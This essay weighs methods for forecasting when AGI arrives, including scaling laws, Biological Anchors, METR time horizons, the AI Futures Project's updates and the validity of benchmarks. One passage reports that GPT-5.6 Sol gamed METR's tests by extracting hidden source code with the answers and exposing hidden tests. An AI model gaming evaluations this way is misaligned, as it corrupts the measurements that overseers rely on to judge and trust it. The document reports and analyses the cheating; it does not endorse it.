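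Evidence for an early date is thin, but so is evidence for a late one, which limits the sceptics' argument. The 2050 date in von der Leyen's speech had no more of a published basis than the 2026 date, and the scientists who asked her to retract 2026 had no reason to prefer 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor deal with this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and so they leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. That is a defensible rule about who has to justify a policy, but it is not evidence about when AGI will come. People who conclude that AGI is far away because nobody has proved that it is near are making a forecast too, even if they don't notice it.

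There is also no neutral probability to fall back on when the date is unknown. Suppose a person knows only that AGI will arrive between one and a hundred years from now. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it comes within ten years is about 9%. If instead every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that one to two years is as probable as 32 to 64, the chance is 50%. Both assumptions look like fair ways to express ignorance, but they would lead someone planning the next decade to prepare very differently. Choosing between them requires some quantity that people have measured over time.

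## The case that a date can be estimated from measured trends

Forecasters who estimate a date for AGI start with a quantity that has grown steadily for years and is somewhat related to AI's abilities. They then choose the level at which AI could meet their definition of AGI or do AI research without people. They calculate a date from the distance to that level and the rate of growth. Because both are uncertain, careful forecasters give a range of dates with a probability for each.

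This estimate requires no theory of intelligence. Like the asteroid calculation, though, it depends on the trend continuing and on a threshold. AI researchers have measured the growth fairly well but have only guessed at the threshold.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers call the average size of its errors the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented a scaling law, in which the loss falls along a power law as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the relation in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report in the RAND review that the relation has held over several orders of magnitude.

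The power law relating loss to compute has the form L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 15 to 20 months.

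A scaling law doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a job right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes about 11% of jobs. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60%. A tester who counts finished jobs sees a leap, even though accuracy per step rose only modestly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent leaps in models' abilities may come from how testers score the models. Sarma and colleagues note that this finding weakens claims of sudden jumps but also fits steady progress driven by scale. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a smooth curve in loss when a system will be able to finish real work, because that depends on how many steps the work has and how many mistakes it tolerates.

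A scaling law also can't provide a date by itself, because it relates loss to compute rather than to time. How much compute developers will buy in 2030 depends on prices and budgets, and a forecaster who could predict both would still need to know how much compute is enough for AGI.

### Biological Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a model called Biological Anchors for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used the human brain as a reference point and estimated when developers would be able to pay for a comparable amount of computation.

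Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors starts with the compute needed to train a system as capable as a human brain, using a wide range of estimates because nobody knows the right figure. It then projects how far the price of compute will fall and how much more developers will spend on their largest training run. Dividing spending by price gives the compute developers can afford in each year. The probability that AGI has arrived by a given year is the probability that developers can afford the required compute by then.

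As an illustration with round numbers that are not Cotra's, suppose developers can afford 10^26 FLOP today and that amount grows fivefold a year. They would reach a requirement of 10^30 FLOP in just under six years and one of 10^36 in just over fourteen. A forecaster who thought the two requirements equally likely would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within six years. If the affordable compute only doubled each year, reaching them would take about 13 and 33 years.

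Cotra's median estimate was about 2050, with much of the probability in the 2030s and 2040s. Compute and training efficiency then grew faster than she had assumed. In 2022 she moved her estimate earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who have put newer trend data into similar models get central dates around 2030.

Those corrections all concern things people can measure, but the requirement itself is no better known than before. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, depending on which of its activities the estimator counts, and nobody has shown that a system with as much compute as a brain would be as capable as one. Sarma and colleagues cite the criticism that the model may leave people's differing beliefs about such parameters unchanged. They add that no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce the results. Holden Karnofsky,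 who founded the research programme at Open Philanthropy that Cotra worked in, defended the model in 2021 as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. That is a fair description, though the bounds are only as reliable as the assumption about brains.

### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, without considering the brain or compute. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. These people have about five years' experience on average but don't know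 the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

An AI agent, meaning a model with software tools and a program that runs it step by step, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring, and correct the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

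p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the length at which p is one half. If an agent has H = 2 hours and b = 1, its chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes under METR's original method. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

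In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these results, in minutes:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

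In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by as much as a fifth. It also warned, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. The intervals are wide too, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of four.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196.5 days, the source of the common figure of about seven months. Counting only models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024, every 89 days. In a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The newer set shortened it by lowering the scores of old models and raising those of recent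 ones, by 55% for GPT-5. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months, which is within this range.

Progress soon outpaced the seven-month doubling time. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old rate implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the staff member already felt that their month-old forecasts were "much too conservative".

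Fithian (2026) raises a statistical objection to the fast rate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian refitted the data without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed since 2024 must come from this easy stretch. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it by February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and the horizon rose to about 12 hours over the next 346 days, doubling roughly every 97 days. Two models with wide intervals can't establish a rate, but there is no sign that growth slowed sharply once the tasks became harder.

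METR's tasks became too short soon afterwards. In May 2026 it began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, though models did worse where the work called for judgement (results summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

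### From a doubling time to a date

If growth continues at a constant rate, the horizon after a time t is H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T), where H0 is the starting horizon and T is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a horizon H is therefore T × log2(H/H0).

The table starts from 12 hours in early February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4.

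| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The slowest doubling time is just under seven months. Using METR's figure of 196.5 days would move the dates in the bottom row about six and eleven weeks earlier. The starting figure matters much less than one might expect from its wide interval. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours, each date would be one doubling time later, and if it was 24 hours, one doubling time earlier.

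Raising the threshold from a working month to a working year delays the date by ten months at the fastest growth rate and two years at the slowest. Changing from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the date by 15 months for the one-month threshold and 29 months for the one-year threshold. The two choices therefore matter about equally, but researchers can argue about the growth rate using data from many models, while nobody has measured the horizon at which a system could replace a software engineer, let alone do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

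The threshold also includes reliability. An employer might want a system that succeeds 99% of the time, and for the hypothetical agent with b = 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. Requiring 99% success therefore adds 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at four months per doubling. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

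A defender of dated forecasts can fairly reply that, because growth is exponential, even a bad guess about the threshold shifts the date relatively little. If the threshold were a horizon of 80,000 hours, a whole working career, a system would reach it in March 2029, April 2030 or April 2033 at the three rates in the table. A forecaster who knows only that the threshold is somewhere between a working month and a career, and who treats every doubling in between as equally likely, gets dates spread evenly from May 2027 to April 2030 at the four-month rate. Without a measured trend, a forecaster who knew only that AGI would arrive within a century could not narrow the date in this way.

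The same arithmetic can be used to work out what a late forecast assumes. The median date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047. At a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would by then be more than a trillion hours, or hundreds of millions of years of work, and no sensible threshold is that high. Someone who expects HLMI in 2047 must therefore think that growth will slow a great deal, or that long horizons on checkable software tasks do not determine when HLMI arrives. Either may be true, but forecasters need to specify which they are assuming.

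According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the growth rate of time horizons since 2024 suggests a median of three years to AGI, even though growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a different trend. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks AI capable of fully improving itself is more likely to come in 2027 than in 2028. He relied partly on recent mathematical results that struck him as creative and partly on TasteVal, which tests whether a model can design good experiments and interpret the results correctly. TasteVal compares models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. Models' scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025,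 and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. A threshold is hard to choose, because a model has already passed the experts and people still direct AI research. The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

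*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Based on data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, while Lifland used four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. This was a judgement based on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

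Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing in August that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also reported strong disagreement about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, all future doublings would fit into 40 months (4 / 0.1), and the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. Such a curve gives a date even if no finite horizon is enough for an automated coder. Because of these uncertainties, they added two methods that don't use the horizon. One, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates revenue.

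Lifland and Kokotajlo have also checked their predictions, which few people who write about AGI do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That estimate does not account for the slower growth in compute and staff that they expected, or for help from AI.

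They graded their own predictions, and averaging these without first grouping them into categories puts progress at 75% of the predicted speed instead of 65%. Even so, an error of a quarter to a third in the speed of progress is much better than chance for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. It counts against the claim that forecasts in this field can't have a track record. But the graded predictions concern 2025, and they don't test the claim that superintelligence follows soon after automated coding.

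Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The company might still do best with both, so the milestone doesn't imply that people have nothing left to add. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who then had the group's earliest forecast, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

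The main cause was METR's report of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The group tried several methods, which gave these dates:

| What the group extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
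| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up that comes with each point on an index of benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that employees report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but several of the methods use Anthropic's internal figures, so they would tend to be wrong together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Employees estimated speed-ups as high as twelvefold in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

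The group concedes that the report's result was unlikely under its model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version had assigned a probability under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one now inferred. The group has mostly concluded that the model was too confident, rather than that METR's estimate is too high. If a single report can move the forecast this far, the range of plausible dates is probably wider than the table shows.

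Others following the same evidence are more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the measurements behind such forecasts. According to Naam, the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's data predict.

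### The version without a date

It is possible to take the trends seriously and still refuse to name a year. Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence by how robust they are:

| Evidence | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific predicted dates | Low |
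| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date. They are one team's judgement, made without a formula, in a text that language models drafted and people reviewed.

The rating for investment is open to question. Sarma and colleagues point out that spending in the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, never came near today's level. The most ambitious single project of that boom received about $500 million over a decade, while large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. People who invest that much must expect something from it. But Sarma and colleagues also say that the companies that spend the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, and that some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will get there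 first. Given those problems, investment is hardly independent evidence.

The low rating for dates is easier to defend, because no forecast of AGI has yet come due and the results depend heavily on parameters that nobody knows. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to treat particular years as tentative and build capacity for a range of scenarios. They still find the evidence informative, because informed estimates have moved from the middle of the century to within a few years, which they think matters much more for planning than whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2030.

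*Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, reaches a similar position based on technical progress, investment and expert opinion. It concludes that transformative effects could emerge "within years rather than decades" but gives no particular year. That forecast would still look poor if AI had changed little by the 2040s, whereas the doubling-time calculations would be wrong only if the growth itself had stopped.

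The European Commission reportedly named Yoshua Bengio among its sources for the claim about 2026, but he is more cautious than that claim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a range of paths that AI could take to 2030 and does not give a year for AGI. The report drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

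## Whether the tests measure general ability

Anyone who calculates a date for AGI from a trend in test scores assumes that a system with a higher score is closer to doing the work people do. If that assumption is wrong, scores could rise for years without AGI coming any closer. The two sides mostly agree about the scores but disagree about how well they measure general ability.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a temperature scale, on which one degree Celsius stands for the same difference everywhere. Because each measure tracks something related to ability rather than ability itself, a model that goes from 10% to 20% on a test may have improved a little or a lot. He thinks this undermines the claim that AI is "hitting the wall" as much as the claim that it is "improving exponentially". Forecasters don't need a perfect scale, but they do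 need to know that systems above a certain score can do the job in question.

### How fast hard tests fell

ARC Prize designed the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 to reveal what people can do that AI still cannot. People can solve all of the games, and a system scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with them. By late July 2026, the official scores were 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard set-up and 99.9% with a different one.

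ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could solve.

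AI systems now score near the maximum on some mathematics tests too. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of advanced mathematics problems. Sarma and colleagues found that AI systems often reach such scores on leading tests within two years of the tests' release.

People who trust the trends can fairly say that ARC-AGI-3 was built to resist memorised answers and that Astra beat it anyway. ARC Prize calls the result a step change. But it had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. On that standard, a low score is evidence that a system lacks something people have, while a perfect score leaves open whether the system can do anything beyond the games.

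### Why Astra has two scores

A test result depends on both the model and the software that runs it, called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model write notes for itself. OpenAI explained in July that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest parts of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at every move.

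The second set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize ran Astra in both set-ups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
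| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that reasons privately and then loses that reasoning does worse than one that puts everything in its notes.

The Next Web takes the sceptical view that the software mattered more than the reasoning, because Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. OpenAI concludes instead that the standard set-up had hidden what its models could do. When it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of memory, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

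OpenAI's experiment also limits the sceptics' argument. If the software explained Astra's result, Sol should have come close to 100% too, but it stayed below 40%, even though the public games it played seem to have been easier for it than the private ones. The model must account for much of the difference. OpenAI also argues that the two kinds of memory match how it trains its models and runs them in its own products. They also bring the conditions closer to those of the human players, who could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

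Forecasters who want to measure a trend should still compare results from the same set-up. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% was measured in one set-up, but the widely repeated comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% combines the effects of a better model and better software. ARC Prize now reports both figures, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

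### Saturation, bad questions and validity

A test can no longer measure progress once models score near its maximum. The next model can gain at most two points on FrontierMath Tier 4, however much better it is at mathematics. Scores level off near the maximum whether or not ability is still growing, so the leveling off is not evidence of a slowdown.

Tests also contain faulty questions. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, that a model could pass by a trick, or that the computer marked wrongly (METR, 2026). Other questions appear in models' training data, and Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this in widely used tests. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's 100 questions, but 30 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it recalls those 30 answers and solves half of the other 70 questions,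 it scores 65% instead of 50%. Marking errors often lower scores, because the marking program rejects correct answers.

The most serious doubt is about validity, or whether a test measures what its users care about. In January 2026, METR listed limits of its own time-horizon measure (METR 2026). Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in 2025, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

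METR also described SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, so models should do worse on more expensive jobs. OpenAI found no relation between price and model success, and METR could not explain why. If task length does not predict success on real freelance jobs, a forecaster can't assume that models with longer horizons on a test will also have longer horizons at work.

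Sarma and colleagues recommend new questions every month, tests that a program generates as the model takes them, and closely guarded private question sets. These changes would reduce saturation and leaks, but they would not make the tests a more valid measure of general ability, because the questions would still be puzzles.

### The ceiling of METR's suite

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what test scores meant in the real world. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

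METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used for most of 2026, because only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, some of which the model fails. If a model completes three of five tasks that each take people 20 hours, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. On the curve with b = 1 from the previous section, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3 hours and 360 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range, but only if the curve has the right shape.

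The intervals are wide too. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that exposed the hidden tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

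| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

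If horizons double every four months, the difference between the first and last figures is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure is too strict if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success is too generous, so the true figure probably lies between the two results. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. This was sensible, but the measurement cannot also confirm the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret it.

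The growth rate has held up better than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in late November. METR treats the time a task takes people as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it. The doubling time could therefore be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

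METR's update of 20 November added much longer tasks, which raised the limit of what its suite can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models that can do a week of work would reach the limit of a suite measuring up to a month of work in less than eight months.

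### Success half the time, or four times in five

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR's 80% horizon is more practical than its 50% horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. This figure also depends on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, and could not rule out 50% higher.

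Using a fixed success rate may also understate the models' ability, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* recommends comparing AI with people's own success rate at each task length. If only 40% of skilled people finish a 20-hour task, a model that finishes it half the time outperforms them. The post predicts, with substantial uncertainty, that AI will match people by this measure around 2026 or 2027. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That is a good reason for doubt, since someone who gives up on a tedious test task might well finish the same work for an employer.

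A model's average score does not show how consistent it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial analysis correctly in all five attempts (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). If every question were equally hard, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). But it could also be right every time on five questions in eight and unreliable on the rest. An employer could use the second kind of system by keeping it away from the questions it is unreliable on, but someone would have to check every answer from the first kind.

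### Test scores and real work

The most direct way to find out what a test score means is to measure people's work. In METR's randomised trial, early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The best models of that period already had time horizons of an hour or two, but METR measured those horizons on self-contained tasks that were new to the people it timed, whereas the programmers in the trial were doing their own jobs.

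The trial's successor failed, as Cotra describes, because programmers avoided doing their normal tasks without AI. Suppose half of a group finishes twice as fast with AI and the other half gains nothing, so the average time saved is 25%. If everyone who gains leaves the study, it will find no effect. The study's failure is therefore some evidence that the tools had become useful, but it doesn't show how useful.

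OpenAI has since published figures from its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. For a rough comparison with METR's figures, the last two rows of the table show METR's curve fitted to each month's pair of results, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

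| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But Naam, who used OpenAI's more detailed figures and adjusted them for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about nine for Google.

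METR found that Astra has a time horizon of a working week at 50% success, about 18 times the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks. Naam estimates the gap at 80% success as 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A constant gap would not matter much to a forecaster, because a factor of 18 is about four doublings, which delays a date by 15 to 17 months at current rates. But the gap at 80% is growing, which makes Naam's objection harder to answer.

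OpenAI's data also suggest why reliability improves so slowly. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length, as it did for the freelance jobs. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved. The figures would understate progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

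METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Companies train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the result, and tests are also easiest to write for those tasks. Scores may therefore rise fastest on the tasks that are least informative about the rest of a job. Sayash Kapoor, who argues against numerical forecasts, said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

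Where answers can be checked, high scores have reflected some real ability. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in November. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If it holds, the rise in mathematics scores is not just an artifact of the tests. But a proof is still a success at a task with a checkable answer, and OpenAI's researchers say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

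The same doubt applies to METR's report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. METR measured the pace of development by scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

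### A result that could settle the question

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming AGI will arrive late if an AI system completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would be strong evidence, but forecasters would want earlier signs, and people could disagree about what counts as "substantially".

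A better test would use real work. An independent group could draw tasks at random from those a company's staff were about to do, before anyone knew whether AI could do them. Specialists and AI agents would each do the tasks, and reviewers would grade the results without knowing who had done them. Drawing tasks at random would prevent staff from choosing ones that suit the agents, and using specialists would make the human completion times comparable to those in real work.

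Repeating this for a year should show which of the two views is right. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from the 16 minutes calculated for October 2026, it would reach a little over two hours by October 2027. At the slower pace since March, it would reach about 25 minutes. A result near two hours would mean that reliability at real research was keeping up with the tests, and the trend would be a much more trustworthy guide to when AI can do AI research. One near 25 minutes would mean that forecasters had extrapolated something other than the ability to do the job. Forecasting a date for AGI would require the same evidence from occupations in which nobody can check the answer by running a program.

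## Whether the trends will continue, slow or speed up

Even a perfect measure of AI's ability at real work would describe only the past, and extending its trend to 2030 assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing. The main drivers are training compute, data and better algorithms, and companies need chips, money and electricity to get the compute. AI has also begun to do part of AI research, which could speed up progress even if some of the other drivers weaken.

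### Compute, money and electricity

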